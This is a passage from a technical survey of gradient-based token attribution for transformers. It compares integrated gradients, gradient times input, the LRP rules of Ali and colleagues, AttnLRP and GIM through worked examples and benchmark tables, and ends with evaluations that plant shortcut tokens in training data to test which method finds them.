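With a baseline of zero, IG computes gradients at points $\alpha x$ between zero and the summed embeddings $x$. Normalisation removes the factor $\alpha$, so except extremely close to zero, the rest of the network receives the same vectors and produces the same output at every point. The gradient at $\alpha x$ is therefore the gradient at $x$ divided by $\alpha$. *Observable Propagation* (2023) derives the corresponding rule for a single layer normalisation, whose gradients are inversely proportional to the length of its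 input.

With $m$ steps, the estimate for one number in an embedding is then

$$\text{IG}_i \approx x_i\,\frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m}\frac{m}{k}\,g_i = x_i g_i\left(1 + \frac{1}{2} + \cdots + \frac{1}{m}\right)$$

The bracket is 5.19 for 100 steps and 7.49 for 1,000. It is the same for every number in every token, so IG ranks the tokens exactly as gradient times input does. This would explain the identical results that Bastings and colleagues report for the two methods on BERT, if their path scaled the whole embedding.

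The output still has to change from its value at the baseline to its value at the input, and it does so where $\alpha^2\sigma^2$ is about as small as $\epsilon$. For an embedding of length 1, this happens at an $\alpha$ of about 0.00003, whereas the first of 100 equal steps is at 0.01. Sampling the range where the output changes would take tens of thousands of equal steps. The completeness check would reveal the problem, because the scores would sum to almost zero, but the usual remedy, adding a few hundred steps, wouldn't help.

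For the vector (3, 3, 1, 1), the output rises from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. These are the scores with $\epsilon = 10^{-12}$:

| Method | Scores of the four numbers | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 1.5, −1.5, 0, 0 | 0 |
| IG, 100 steps | 7.8, −7.8, 0, 0 | 0 |
| IG, exact integral | 22.5, −21.0, −0.25, −0.25 | 1 |

The scores from the exact integral have the right total, but the two largest are far bigger than the output and nearly cancel each other. They come from the enormous slopes where the input is close to zero. If the four inputs form one token's embedding, adding their scores gives that token a sensible score of 1. The individual scores would be very misleading for separate features.

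Mehri, Soleymani Baghshah and Pilehvar (2024), in *LibraGrad*, prove the corresponding results for layer normalisation alone. As $\epsilon$ approaches zero, the total of gradient times input approaches zero, and so does the total of zero-baseline IG with any fixed number of steps. They also measured how far the scores' totals were from the correct values for seven image transformers on 100 ImageNet photographs. The average error was 8.3 for gradient times input and 6.2 for IG with 50 steps. On one of the seven, a large version of CLIP, IG had the larger error, 8.2 compared with 1.3 for gradient times input.

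### When these results apply

The zero-baseline result holds only if the path shrinks everything that enters the first normalisation. If the word vectors shrink to zero while the position and segment vectors stay fixed, the path doesn't end at zero. The summed vector changes direction, so the gradients are no longer rescaled copies of one another. A baseline of mask tokens also avoids the zero-baseline problem because the summed vector changes direction along the path.

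GPT-2 and most newer language models instead normalise a copy of each layer's input, while the residual connection carries the original vector forward unnormalised. Halving an embedding then makes it smaller relative to what the layers add to it, which can change the output. The dot product of the embedding with its gradient therefore need not be close to zero, and the slopes along the path need not be rescaled copies of one another.

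Many of these models also use RMSNorm, which divides by the root mean square of the vector and doesn't subtract the mean:

$$\text{RMSNorm}(x) = g \odot \frac{x}{\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{d}\sum_i x_i^2 + \epsilon}}$$

Here $d$ is the number of entries in the vector and $g$ is the gain. Adding a constant to every entry now changes the result, so the mean slope need not be zero.

The constant $\epsilon$ is much larger in these models as well. *Near-Zero Token Embeddings Silently Stall Training in Gated Sequence Models* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) gives values of $10^{-6}$ or $10^{-5}$ and reports that ordinary token embeddings have lengths near 1. In Nemotron-3-Nano-4B, which combines attention with recurrent layers, $\epsilon$ exceeds the mean square of the vector once the vector's length falls below about 0.18. Nearly a fifth of a straight path from zero to an embedding of length 1 lies in that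 region, compared with about 0.003 per cent in BERT, so even 20 steps would sample it.

*Jacobian Scopes* (2026) compares gradient times input with 20-point IG on newer models. It replaces the top-scored tokens with zero vectors and measures the fall in the log probability of the correct next token. These are the results on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, where a more negative change is better.

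| Model | Gradient times input | IG |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | −1.72 | −1.71 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | −1.39 | −1.39 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | −1.28 | −1.19 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −1.12 | −0.69 |
| Gemma 3 1B | −1.56 | −0.69 |
| Gemma 3 4B | −1.70 | −1.50 |

Integrated gradients (IG) and gradient times input evidently don't rank tokens identically in the Llama and Gemma models. They may in the Qwen models, but different rankings can also produce the same average. IG did better than gradient times input on a German-to-English translation task with the larger Gemma model, so computing the extra gradients can improve results.

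### Holding the divisor and the attention weights constant

Ali and colleagues fix this by treating the divisor $\sqrt{\sigma^2 + \epsilon}$ as a constant when computing gradients. The network's predictions don't change. In the backward pass, layer normalisation now only subtracts the mean and multiplies by a fixed number, so it is linear and preserves the total. In the example of (3, 3, 1, 1), the slopes become 0.75, −0.25, −0.25 and −0.25. The scores are 2.25, −0.75, −0.25 and −0.25, which sum to the output of 1.

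A companion rule for attention heads treats the attention weights as constants, so the head computes a fixed weighted average of the tokens' values. A token gets credit for the content it passes on but none for its role as a query or key in setting the weights. Edin, Christensen and colleagues object in *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) that this may discard crucial information.

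Ali and colleagues derive both rules as forms of LRP. If $R(y_j)$ is the credit that has reached output $j$ of a component, input $i$ receives

$$R(x_i) = \sum_j \frac{x_i c_{ij}}{\sum_k x_k c_{kj}}\,R(y_j)$$

For an attention head, $c_{ij}$ is the attention weight of output $j$ on input $i$. For layer normalisation over $N$ numbers, $c_{ij}$ is $1 - 1/N$ when $i = j$ and $-1/N$ otherwise. The divisor scales every $c_{ij}$ equally, so it cancels.

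These formulas don't have to be programmed, because deep-learning software has a command that marks a quantity as constant in the backward pass. Ali and colleagues apply it to the divisors and attention weights, then run ordinary gradient times input. On SST-2 this took 0.012 seconds per example, compared with 0.017 seconds without the change, because the backward pass has less to compute.

Their rule freezes only the divisor, but *Playing the network backward* uses a version that also freezes the mean. In the four-number example, this version gives the first number a score of 3 and the others 0. The scores total 3, although the output is 1, because the frozen mean acts like a bias and accounts for the remaining −2. When only the divisor is frozen, the slopes still have a mean of zero, as Xu and colleagues prove, so the plain mean is no more usable than before.

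Edin and colleagues explain why freezing the divisor might give better scores. A token's vector is a sum of contributions from earlier parts of the network. Removing one contribution usually shortens the vector, so normalisation scales up the others, which partly makes up for the loss. The ordinary gradient includes this compensation, so it understates each contribution's importance. With the divisor frozen, the gradient measures what each contribution adds at the current scale.

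The gradients that the repair ignores matter during training. Xu and colleagues trained networks with both the mean and the standard deviation treated as constants in the backward pass. The networks performed worse than with ordinary gradients on six of eight datasets, and an English-to-German translation model failed to converge. Computing an attribution doesn't change the trained weights, so the repair doesn't cause these problems.

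### Tests of the repair

Ali and colleagues first plotted the sum of the scores against the model's output for each example, using a classifier of SST-2 sentences and one that reads handwritten digits as graphs of small image patches. With both rules, the points lay close to the diagonal, where the sum equals the output. Ali and colleagues attribute the small remaining gaps to biases. For ordinary gradient times input, the sums followed the outputs much less closely, and on the digits the two were almost anticorrelated. The rules are built to preserve the total, so the plot mainly confirms that they work as intended and doesn't show that they assign the scores to the right tokens.

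The activation test starts from a text of only unknown tokens and restores the original tokens from the highest-scored to the lowest, recording the probability of the correct class along the way. A larger area under the resulting probability curve means the method ranked the useful tokens higher. For the two graph datasets, the test adds nodes to an empty graph.

| Dataset | Random order | Gradient times input | Attention rule | Normalisation rule | Both rules |
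|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | .664 | .847 | .855 | .907 | .908 |
| IMDB | .673 | .920 | .911 | .935 | .939 |
| Tweets, emotion | .516 | .652 | .675 | .735 | .750 |
| Tweets, hate speech | .640 | .772 | .797 | .829 | .838 |
| Tweets, sentiment | .484 | .651 | .668 | .710 | .713 |
| MELD, sentiment in dialogue | .460 | .591 | .594 | .632 | .635 |
| SEMAINE, emotion in dialogue | .432 | .529 | .544 | .593 | .606 |
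| MNIST digits as graphs | .324 | .942 | .942 | .947 | .948 |
| BACE, molecules | .624 | .646 | .645 | .702 | .707 |

The normalisation rule accounts for most of the improvement on every dataset. On SST-2 it raises the area by .060, and adding the attention rule raises it by only another .001. The attention rule alone slightly lowers the result on IMDB and BACE.

The attention rule looks more useful in the pruning test, which removes tokens from the smallest absolute score upwards and measures the squared change in the logits. A smaller area under the resulting curve is better. On SST-2 the area was 2.10 for gradient times input, 1.78 with the normalisation rule and 1.56 with both rules, compared with 3.97 for random order. On BACE, gradient times input without either rule did worse than random order (2.06 against 1.95), while adding both rules reduced the area to 1.61.

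These results don't transfer directly to a fine-tuned BERT. Ali and colleagues' text classifiers took their embeddings from a pretrained BERT, but the SST-2 model reached only 81.3 per cent accuracy, compared with 93.5 per cent for BERT-base. The comparison also leaves out IG. Ordinary gradient times input performed well, which suggests that the scored vectors had already passed through the first normalisation, since scores made up of rounding errors should do no better than random order.

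They applied the repaired scores to a publicly available DistilBERT classifier to test for gender bias in how names affect film-review sentiment. They found no consistent difference between male and female names, although common Western male names such as "lee" and "barry" pushed predictions most strongly towards positive. They see it as an advantage that this analysis needs no altered sentences, but altering the names would be the obvious way to check whether the scores were right.

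Mehri and colleagues' experiments on images also point to normalisation as the main problem. They repaired several components of an image transformer at once and used FullGrad+, which combines gradient times input scores from every layer with the scores of the biases. They then removed patches from the highest-scored down and measured the loss of accuracy, on a scale where higher is better:

| Components repaired | Score |
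|---|---|
| All | 71.7 |
| All except attention | 65.2 |
| All except layer normalisation | 49.9 |
| All except attention and layer normalisation | 61.2 |
| None | 48.0 |

Leaving out the normalisation repair lowered the score the most. But leaving out the attention repair as well brought the score back up to 61.2, so the effects of the repairs don't simply add up. The full set of repairs didn't always help either. On another image transformer, it raised the score of ordinary gradient times input from 34.4 to 38.6 on ImageNet but lowered it from 25.5 to 21.6 on a set of X-rays.

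### What the repair gives up

The repaired gradient is no longer the slope of the network's output. In the four-number example, it implies that increasing the whole vector by 1 per cent would raise the output by 1 per cent, but the output would stay the same. The ordinary gradient is the right choice for predicting the effect of a small change.

The repair also breaks implementation invariance, because it depends on which step of the computation the software treats as the divisor. Suppose one network contains a standard layer normalisation and another computes the same function with general-purpose operations that the rule doesn't cover. For (3, 3, 1, 1), the scores are 2.25, −0.75, −0.25 and −0.25 in the first network, and 1.5, −1.5, 0 and 0 in the second. Anyone comparing models with different architectures would have to check that a difference in scores didn't come from how their code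 implements normalisation.

The dummy axiom, which requires a score of zero for features that never affect the output, can also fail. With $\epsilon$ set to zero, layer normalisation turns the larger of two different numbers into 1 and the smaller into −1. A network that outputs $\text{ReLU}(y_1) + \text{ReLU}(-y_1)$ therefore always returns 1, whatever the inputs. At (3, 1), the ordinary gradient gives both inputs a score of 0. The repaired version gives them 1.5 and −0.5, which sum to the output of 1, as the repair is designed to ensure. An auditor using these scores to check whether the network ignores either input would wrongly conclude that it uses both.

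## Attention: double counting and cancelled gradients

Edin and colleagues show that gradient times input can count the same input twice when attention multiplies a query by a key. They also show that the softmax can shrink the gradient of an influential attention score to almost nothing.

### Counting an input twice

Both factors in an attention score depend on the input. Edin and colleagues illustrate the consequence with single numbers. Let the input $X$ be 3, and let the network multiply it by 4 to get a query and by 5 to get a key. The query is 12, the key is 15 and their product is 180, so setting $X$ to zero would lower the product by 180. The product rule gives a slope of

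$$4 \times 15 + 12 \times 5 = 120$$

and gradient times input is therefore $3 \times 120 = 360$, twice the real change.

The first term in the slope holds the key fixed at 15 and the second holds the query fixed at 12, but setting $X$ to zero makes both the key and the query zero. The product is $20X^2$, which is homogeneous of degree 2, so the doubling follows from Euler's theorem. IG with a baseline of zero gives $X$ the correct 180.

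Transformers contain other products too. An attention head multiplies its weights by the values, and the feed-forward networks of many newer models multiply two transformed copies of their input, one of which acts as a gate. The inflation is uneven because residual connections carry part of each token's vector around these products, and gradient times input counts that part only once. It therefore exaggerates what reaches the output through the products relative to what goes around them. This can change the ranking of tokens, whereas uniform inflation would not.

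### Dividing the gradient at products

*AttnLRP* (Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues, 2024) adapts layer-wise relevance propagation to attention. When a network multiplies $N$ numbers, its rule gives each one $1/N$ of the credit for the product. One justification comes from Shapley values with a baseline of zero. If the numbers change from zero to their actual values one at a time, the product stays at zero until the last one changes, and each number comes last in $1/N$ of the possible orders. The rule is equivalent to halving the gradient at every product of two factors, which reduces the 360 to 180.

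An attention head adds up many such products. Entry $p$ of its output for token $j$ is $o_{jp} = \sum_i a_{ji}v_{ip}$. AttnLRP divides the credit for this entry, $R_{jp}$, among the terms in proportion to their size, then splits each term's credit equally between the weight and the value:

$$R(a_{ji}) = \sum_p \frac{a_{ji}v_{ip}}{2\,o_{jp}}\,R_{jp}, \qquad R(v_{ip}) = \sum_j \frac{a_{ji}v_{ip}}{2\,o_{jp}}\,R_{jp}$$

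AttnLRP also holds the divisor in layer normalisation constant, as Ali and colleagues do. They hold the attention weights constant too, whereas AttnLRP passes the weights' share of the credit back through the softmax to the queries and keys.

Achtibat and colleagues tested the method on an image transformer and on Meta's language model Llama 2 7B. They removed parts of the input in order of score, once starting with the lowest and once with the highest, and measured the area between the two resulting curves, where a larger area is better.

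| Method | ImageNet | IMDB | Wikipedia, next word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.01 | −0.01 | −0.07 |
| Gradient times input | 0.80 | 0.12 | 0.18 |
| IG | 1.54 | 1.23 | 4.05 |
| Ali and colleagues' rules | 2.53 | 1.72 | 7.85 |
| AttnLRP | 6.19 | 2.50 | 10.93 |

The ImageNet column makes the treatment of attention look more important than it is. On images, AttnLRP used an extra noise-reduction rule, and Ali and colleagues' method scored 6.06 with the same rule. AttnLRP's advantage on text is clearer because neither method used the rule there.

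Halving the gradient gives the exact change only in special cases. If $X$ falls from 3 to 1 instead of to zero, the product falls from 180 to 20, a change of 160. The ordinary gradient predicts a change of 240 and the halved one predicts 120. Edin and colleagues, who use the same correction, acknowledge that it is also inexact for the parts of a network that affect the key much more than the query. If $X$ affected only the key, removing it would still lower the product by 180. The ordinary gradient would predict this correctly, but the halved one would predict 90.

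The same happens when one token attends to another, because one supplies the query and the other the key. Removing either token alone takes away the whole 180. Halving gives each token 90, which is a reasonable way to divide the total but understates the effect of removing just one of them.

Equal splitting also breaks implementation invariance. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows this with the product $x_1x_2x_3$ at (2, 3, 4). If a network computes $(x_1x_2)x_3$, the rule splits the output of 24 equally between $x_1x_2$ and $x_3$, then halves the first share, so the scores are 6, 6 and 12. If the network computes $x_1(x_2x_3)$, they are 12, 6 and 6. Applying the rule to all three factors at once would give each 8.

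You and colleagues also built two networks with the same weights that used attention without a softmax. One multiplied queries and keys first and the other multiplied keys and values first, so both computed the same function of handwritten digits. AttnLRP's scores for the two networks had a correlation of only 0.79, while IG's were identical. A standard transformer applies a softmax between the two multiplications, which prevents this regrouping, so the example matters most for models with linear attention.

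### How redundant positions cancel

Attention weights always sum to 1, so a head can give one position more weight only by taking weight from the others. Let $f$ be the model's output and let $g_k$ be its slope with respect to the weight $a_k$. Raising the score $s_j$ raises its own weight at the rate $a_j(1 - a_j)$ and lowers every other weight $a_k$ at the rate $a_ja_k$. The chain rule gives

$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial s_j} = a_j(1 - a_j)g_j - \sum_{k \neq j} a_ja_kg_k = a_j\sum_{k \neq j} a_k(g_j - g_k)$$

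where the second step replaces $1 - a_j$ with the sum of the other weights. Each term contains the difference between two slopes, so positions with the same effect on the output contribute nothing to each other's gradients.

Edin and colleagues use an example with weights of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 and values of 1, 1 and 0. If the head's output is also the model's output, it is 1, and the slopes $g_k$ equal the values. The gradient of the first score is

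$$0.5\,\big[0.5(1 - 1) + 0(1 - 0)\big] = 0$$

and the same calculation gives 0 for the second. If the first score drops so low that its weight disappears, the second position takes over and the output is still 1. If both scores drop, all the weight moves to the third position and the output falls to 0. Edin and colleagues call this attention self-repair.

Tokens at the first two positions still get credit for the values they supply, but not for their contribution to the queries and keys, which determine where the head attends. A token elsewhere that supplies the query can lose credit too. Changing its query could move attention away from both positions at once, but its gradient through the scores is zero because both scores have zero gradients.

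In practice, softmax weights are never exactly zero, so the gradient is small instead of zero. With scores of 6, 6 and 0, the weights are about 0.499, 0.499 and 0.001, and the gradient with respect to the first score is about 0.0006. Edin and colleagues prove that if all positions with weights above some threshold have equal slopes $g_k$, the gradients with respect to their scores shrink in proportion to that threshold.

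This differs from ordinary saturation, which needs only one position:

| Case | Weights | Values | Output | Gradient of the first score | Output without the first position | Output without the first two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saturation | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Cancellation | 0.5, 0.5, 0 | 1, 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Neither | 0.5, 0.5, 0 | 1, 0, 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |

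Removing the first position shows its importance when attention is saturated, but not in the cancellation row. Similarly, deleting one enthusiastic word from a review doesn't show that word's importance if another is enough for a positive prediction.

*AtP* (2024) describes an earlier repair for the saturated case. The method uses gradients to estimate what would happen if a component of a language model took its value from a different input. Gradients approximate saturated attention poorly, so the method recomputes the softmax with the replaced query or key and uses the gradient only from there onwards. In the cancellation row, however, replacing the first key would leave the recomputed output at 1. The method also randomly drops parts of the gradient in the backward pass to expose components whose large positive and negative effects cancel.

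AttnLRP doesn't remove the cancellation either. Its softmax rule multiplies each score by the ordinary derivative, so the queries and keys in the example get no credit.

### A higher temperature in the backward pass

Edin and colleagues' own method, Gradient Interaction Modifications (GIM), changes how the gradient passes through the softmax. It leaves the model's predictions unchanged, but for the backward pass it recomputes the weights with all the scores divided by a temperature of 2, which makes the weights more even. With scores of 6, 6 and 0, the recomputed weights are about 0.488, 0.488 and 0.024. The formula then gives a gradient of 0.012 for the first score, about 19 times the original, because the third position, whose value is different, now has enough weight to affect the result.

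The new gradient is still far smaller than the drop of 1 when both positions lose their weight. There is no proof that a temperature of 2 or any other value recovers this joint effect. Edin and colleagues arrived at the change by experiment and found that the resulting gradient matched the effect of removing two scores together better than the ordinary gradient did.

To find out how common self-repair is, one study examined sets of attention weights that included at least one of the most important 1 per cent. It counted a set as a case of self-repair when at least two positions had weights above 0.01 and the standard deviation of those positions' slopes was less than a tenth of their average slope. Every input contained such cases, with an average of 65 to 1,200 per input depending on the model and dataset. Removing the two largest scores together generally had a bigger effect than the sum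 of the effects of removing each separately.

These counts are small relative to the number of sets of attention weights a model computes. Even BERT-base, which is smaller than the models tested, has 144 attention heads and computes 43,200 sets for a text of 300 tokens. But the search covered only the sets with the most important weights, so the cases it found may be disproportionately important.

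GIM also holds the divisor in layer normalisation constant, and it halves the gradient where the model multiplies queries by keys, attention weights by values, and the two parts of a gated feed-forward network. A token's score is the dot product of this modified gradient with the difference between the token's embedding and a whitespace token's. The calculation takes about as long as ordinary gradient times input.

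### Tests on seven language models

Edin and colleagues compared GIM with other gradient methods on seven instruction-tuned language models from Google's Gemma, Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen families. Each model answered yes or no to prompts from six datasets. In BoolQ the questions are about Wikipedia articles, in FEVER and SciFact they are about whether a document supports a claim, in HateXplain about whether a post is hate speech, and in the other two about the sentiment of tweets and film reviews. The comparison used between 199 and 300 examples from each dataset.

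Comprehensiveness here is the average fall in output, as a share of its original value, as tokens are replaced with whitespace, starting with the highest-scored. These are the results on BoolQ, where higher is better. AttnLRP had no implementation for Gemma.

| Model | Gradient times input | IG | DeepLIFT | AttnLRP | GIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 2B | 0.09 | 0.51 | 0.41 | – | 0.59 |
| Gemma-2 9B | 0.00 | 0.20 | 0.15 | – | 0.43 |
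| Llama-3.2 1B | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.26 | 0.66 | 0.69 |
| Llama-3.2 3B | 0.45 | 0.52 | 0.36 | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 0.39 | 0.40 | 0.31 | 0.61 | 0.60 |
| Qwen-2.5 1.5B | 0.27 | 0.00 | 0.20 | 0.67 | 0.68 |
| Qwen-2.5 3B | 0.57 | 0.48 | 0.34 | 0.65 | 0.61 |

IG's performance varied widely between models. On Gemma-2 2B, it had slightly higher comprehensiveness than GIM on FEVER, SciFact and the tweets. On Llama-3.2 1B, it beat gradient times input only on BoolQ, and only by 0.02, despite needing many more gradient computations.

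On Qwen2.5 1.5B, IG scored between 0.00 and 0.03 on five of the six datasets and 0.40 on the tweets, the shortest texts. In the earlier LAMBADA results, IG and gradient times input performed about equally well on a Qwen2.5 model of the same size, so the architecture alone probably doesn't explain the low scores. Text length or the choice of baseline may be responsible, but the results don't establish either.

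GIM and AttnLRP were much closer to each other than to the older methods. Across the 30 combinations of model and dataset with results for both, GIM had higher comprehensiveness in 17 and AttnLRP in 9, with 4 ties, and both averaged 0.69. Many of the gaps were smaller than the standard deviations Edin and colleagues report. GIM did somewhat better on sufficiency, averaging 0.36 compared with 0.39 for AttnLRP. Sufficiency is measured by replacing the lowest-scored tokens first, so lower values are better.

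Using whitespace as both GIM's reference and the replacement in the test could favour GIM. But this can't explain GIM's advantage over gradient times input, because GIM's scoring formula with an unmodified gradient gives the same results as gradient times input. A separate problem is that Llama-3.2 1B answered "positive" for nearly every tweet and film review. Edin and colleagues point out that an attribution can be faithful to a model that performs badly. But with so little variation in the answers, these two datasets are a weak test of whether a method can find the words that distinguish a positive review from a negative one.

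### Which changes help

Edin and colleagues also removed each of the three changes from GIM in turn, and separately added each one to the unmodified gradient, using five of the models and all six datasets. Averaging their results gives the following figures.

| Changes to the backward pass | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.38 | 0.60 |
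| Higher temperature | 0.37 | 0.65 |
| Constant divisor | 0.39 | 0.58 |
| Halving at products | 0.49 | 0.56 |
| Higher temperature and constant divisor | 0.36 | 0.60 |
| Higher temperature and halving | 0.55 | 0.56 |
| Constant divisor and halving | 0.66 | 0.32 |
| All three | 0.67 | 0.29 |

The constant divisor and halving account for nearly all of the improvement, and they work much better together than separately. Adding the higher temperature to them raises comprehensiveness by only 0.01 and lowers sufficiency by 0.03. Without them, the higher temperature makes both measures slightly worse.

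The averages support Edin and colleagues' conclusion that every change contributes, but the contributions are unequal. Correcting double counting appears to matter more in these tests than correcting self-repair. Alternatively, a temperature of 2 may correct too little of the cancellation, as in the worked example. Raising the temperature isn't an easy solution, because very high temperatures made the results worse for several models. Edin and colleagues chose 2 based on the results for Gemma-2 2B on FEVER and HateXplain, which are also part of the main comparison.

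The changes also help rank a model's internal components. The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark keeps the highest-ranked connections in a model, replaces the signals on the others with those from a different input, and measures how much of the original behaviour remains. GIM averaged 2.13 across tasks and models, against 1.56 for a version of IG and 0.93 for the ordinary gradient. GIM and IG tied on a second measure, which ignores the signs of the scores.

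Arora and colleagues have since beaten GIM on this benchmark with a method that learns the scores. It averaged 5.6 on the official hidden test set, while the next-best entry averaged 1.95. They also criticise the measure used for these figures because it has no upper limit, so a few very high values can hide poor ones, and because it depends mostly on how well large parts of the network perform.

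Their comparison of rankings suggests that gradient methods may need more correction in feed-forward blocks than in attention. The weaker gradient methods' rankings matched the learned scores fairly well for attention heads but not for feed-forward blocks. Halving the gradient at the gate inside those blocks could therefore be an important part of GIM's advantage. The published ablations don't test this, since they halve the gradient at all three kinds of product or at none.

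### When the joint effect is the right target

Edin and colleagues use Judea Pearl's example of a firing squad to explain why they want the joint effect. Two soldiers shoot a prisoner, and either shot would have been fatal. Stopping one soldier wouldn't save the prisoner, so testing the soldiers one at a time suggests that neither caused the death.

Edin and colleagues doubt that a method should always measure the joint effect of redundant attention scores. If a change to the input would alter several of these scores, the method should estimate what happens when they all change. If it would alter only one, the others will compensate, and the small ordinary gradient is correct. Working out which case applies is difficult because the number of paths from an early layer to a late one grows exponentially with depth. GIM assumes that all the interacting scores change, which Edin and colleagues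 call a naive solution.

You et al. instead judge methods by leave-one-out, the change in output when a single token is removed. On a BERT classifier for film-review sentences, the average correlation with leave-one-out was −0.05 for IG, 0.22 for AttnLRP and 0.52 for the rules of Ali et al. They attribute AttnLRP's lower correlation to its treatment of the softmax. Holding the attention weights constant improved agreement with leave-one-out most in the middle and late layers.

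But leave-one-out misses redundant words, so a method can disagree with it for a good reason. You and colleagues also removed tokens cumulatively and measured the gap between removing the lowest-scored tokens first and removing the highest-scored first. On the longer IMDB reviews, the gap was 3.14 for leave-one-out's own ranking, 6.36 for AttnLRP, 6.75 for Ali and colleagues' rules and −0.72 for IG, which had also done badly on agreement with leave-one-out. Long reviews often repeat the same opinion, which may be why a ranking based on single deletions did only half as well as the two propagation methods.

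Redundancy can also make gradients look too large. In *Hidden Heroes and Gradient Bloats*, Ye (2026) trained small four-layer transformers to reverse or sort lists of numbers. Each had 20 components (attention heads and feed-forward networks). Ye ranked the components by the size of the gradient with respect to their weights, and again by how much accuracy fell when he replaced a component's output with its average. The correlation between the two rankings averaged 0.72 for reversing and 0.27 for sorting, and was −0.18 in one sorting model.

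Many components with large gradients in the sorting models seemed unimportant when removed one at a time. Removing one lowered accuracy by 3.1 percentage points on average, but removing all of them together lowered it by 43.8 points. Ye describes this as 14 times the damage that the individual results predict. The comparison exaggerates the effect of redundancy, because removing several components would lower accuracy more than removing one even if they worked independently.

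Ye concludes that gradients overvalue these components. But their high ranking is reasonable if they are judged by their joint effect, since the model can't sort well without the group. Using gradients to decide what to remove from a network is risky, because removing two other components with small gradients lowered accuracy on the reversing task by 36.4 points on average. These experiments measured gradients of weights, not input attributions, and Ye hasn't tested whether the pattern appears in pretrained language models.

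### Integrated gradients at every layer

Some researchers apply IG inside the transformer instead of changing the backward pass. Mersha and Kalita (2026), in *Explainable AI*, compute it separately for each layer's input, with a baseline for that layer's token vectors. They then combine the token scores with the gradient of the output with respect to the attention weights, and carry the result through the layers to produce one signed score per token.

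Using attention weights instead of attention scores avoids the cancellation in the softmax. In the example with two redundant positions, the gradients with respect to the weights are 1, 1 and 0, so both useful positions stand out. However, each gradient measures the effect of changing one weight alone, even though raising one weight always lowers others.

In later layers, attention has mixed information from the rest of the sentence into the vector at the position of "funny", so a high score there may partly belong to other words. IG is complete within each layer, but combining it with attention gradients doesn't guarantee that the total is preserved. With 50 steps per layer, the method would need 600 gradient computations on BERT-base, compared with 50 for ordinary IG.

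Mersha and Kalita report attributions more faithful than those from established methods for BERT on sentiment and document classification, two multilingual models on hate speech, and an image transformer.

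## Tests with planted shortcuts

In tests by You and colleagues, the ranking of attribution methods depended on whether words were removed singly or cumulatively, and neither test could establish which words the model had relied on. Bastings and colleagues point out that other substitutes for knowing this, including human judgement, gradients and simpler models fitted to the original one, led to conflicting recommendations. To know in advance which tokens matter, they add a rule to the training data that ties certain tokens to the label, check that the model has learned it, and count how often each method ranks those tokens first.

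### Building a model with a known answer

The planted tokens are new vocabulary entries, so they never occur in the original texts. Bastings and colleagues use three kinds of shortcut:

| Shortcut | Rule | Tokens to find |
|---|---|---|
| Single token | #0 means label 0 and #1 means label 1 | 1 |
| Token in context | #0 or #1 determines the label, but only if a third special token is also present | 2 |
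| Ordered pair | The label is 0 if #0 comes before #1, and 1 if it comes after | 2 |

The two-token rules imitate cues such as "7 out of 10", where neither number reveals the rating alone and the order matters.

To make each example, they copy a text from the dataset, insert the tokens at random positions and set the label according to the rule. These examples make each dataset 20 per cent larger. For the two-token rules, they also insert one of the tokens into some of the original texts without changing the label, so that the token also appears where it does not predict the label.

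They then tested models on a set of texts that all contain the shortcut. BERT models trained on the mixed data reached at least 99.7 per cent accuracy, while models trained only on the original data got 50 per cent, the same as guessing. The shortcut is therefore necessary for predicting these labels, and the models trained on the mixed data must be using it. Learning the shortcut lowered average accuracy on the original test sets by no more than 0.6 percentage points.

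The datasets are SST2 (about 20 tokens per text), IMDB (texts about ten times as long) and a collection of Wikipedia comments labelled for toxicity. Only 9 per cent of the comments are toxic, and one phrase is enough to make a comment toxic. Bastings and colleagues tested BERT-base and an LSTM, an older kind of recurrent network that processes a text one token at a time.

Their main measure is precision, the share of the planted tokens that appear in the top $k$ places, where $k$ is the number of planted tokens. With two planted tokens, a method that always finds one and misses the other scores .50. They also report the mean rank, which is how far down the list someone has to read, on average, to find all the planted tokens.

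### Results for BERT and the LSTM

The table shows precision scores for BERT, with IG computed on the logit. LIME is the only method in the table that doesn't use gradients. It replaces random sets of tokens, records the model's outputs and fits a linear model to them.

| Method | SST2 single | SST2 context | SST2 pair | IMDB single | IMDB context | IMDB pair | Toxicity single | Toxicity context | Toxicity pair |
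|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, L1 or L2 norm | .99 | .99 | 1.00 | .99 | .87 | .96 | .99 | .99 | 1.00 |
| Gradient, mean | .41 | .44 | .42 | .41 | .38 | .41 | .41 | .45 | .44 |
| Gradient times input | .29 | .58 | .31 | .59 | .35 | .50 | .41 | .43 | .47 |
| IG, zero baseline | .29 | .58 | .31 | .59 | .35 | .50 | .41 | .43 | .47 |
| IG, padding baseline | .79 | .27 | .14 | .28 | .47 | .27 | .36 | .46 | .18 |
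| IG, mask baseline | .71 | .58 | .71 | .99 | .62 | .61 | .69 | .50 | .47 |
| LIME, 100 samples | .89 | .80 | .71 | .91 | .62 | .44 | .67 | .54 | .51 |
| LIME, 1,000 samples | .97 | .87 | .77 | .99 | .75 | .70 | .98 | .58 | .75 |
| LIME, 3,000 samples | .98 | .88 | .77 | .99 | .77 | .71 | 1.00 | .59 | .78 |

The length of the plain gradient matched or beat every other method in eight of the nine columns. In the ninth, LIME with 3,000 samples beat it by .01. IG from a zero baseline gave the same figures as gradient times input, as expected with layer normalisation.

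The mask baseline beat the padding baseline in eight of the nine columns and raised IG's average precision from .36 to .65. Going from 100 to 1,000 steps changed the mask results by at most .02 when IG explained the logit. When it explained the probability, the extra steps helped with the token-in-context shortcut on SST2 (.37 to .48) and IMDB (.34 to .47), but hardly anywhere else. With 100 steps and the mask baseline, logits gave higher precision than probabilities in all nine columns. This goes against Lerma and Lucas's advice to use probabilities for methods that average over a path.

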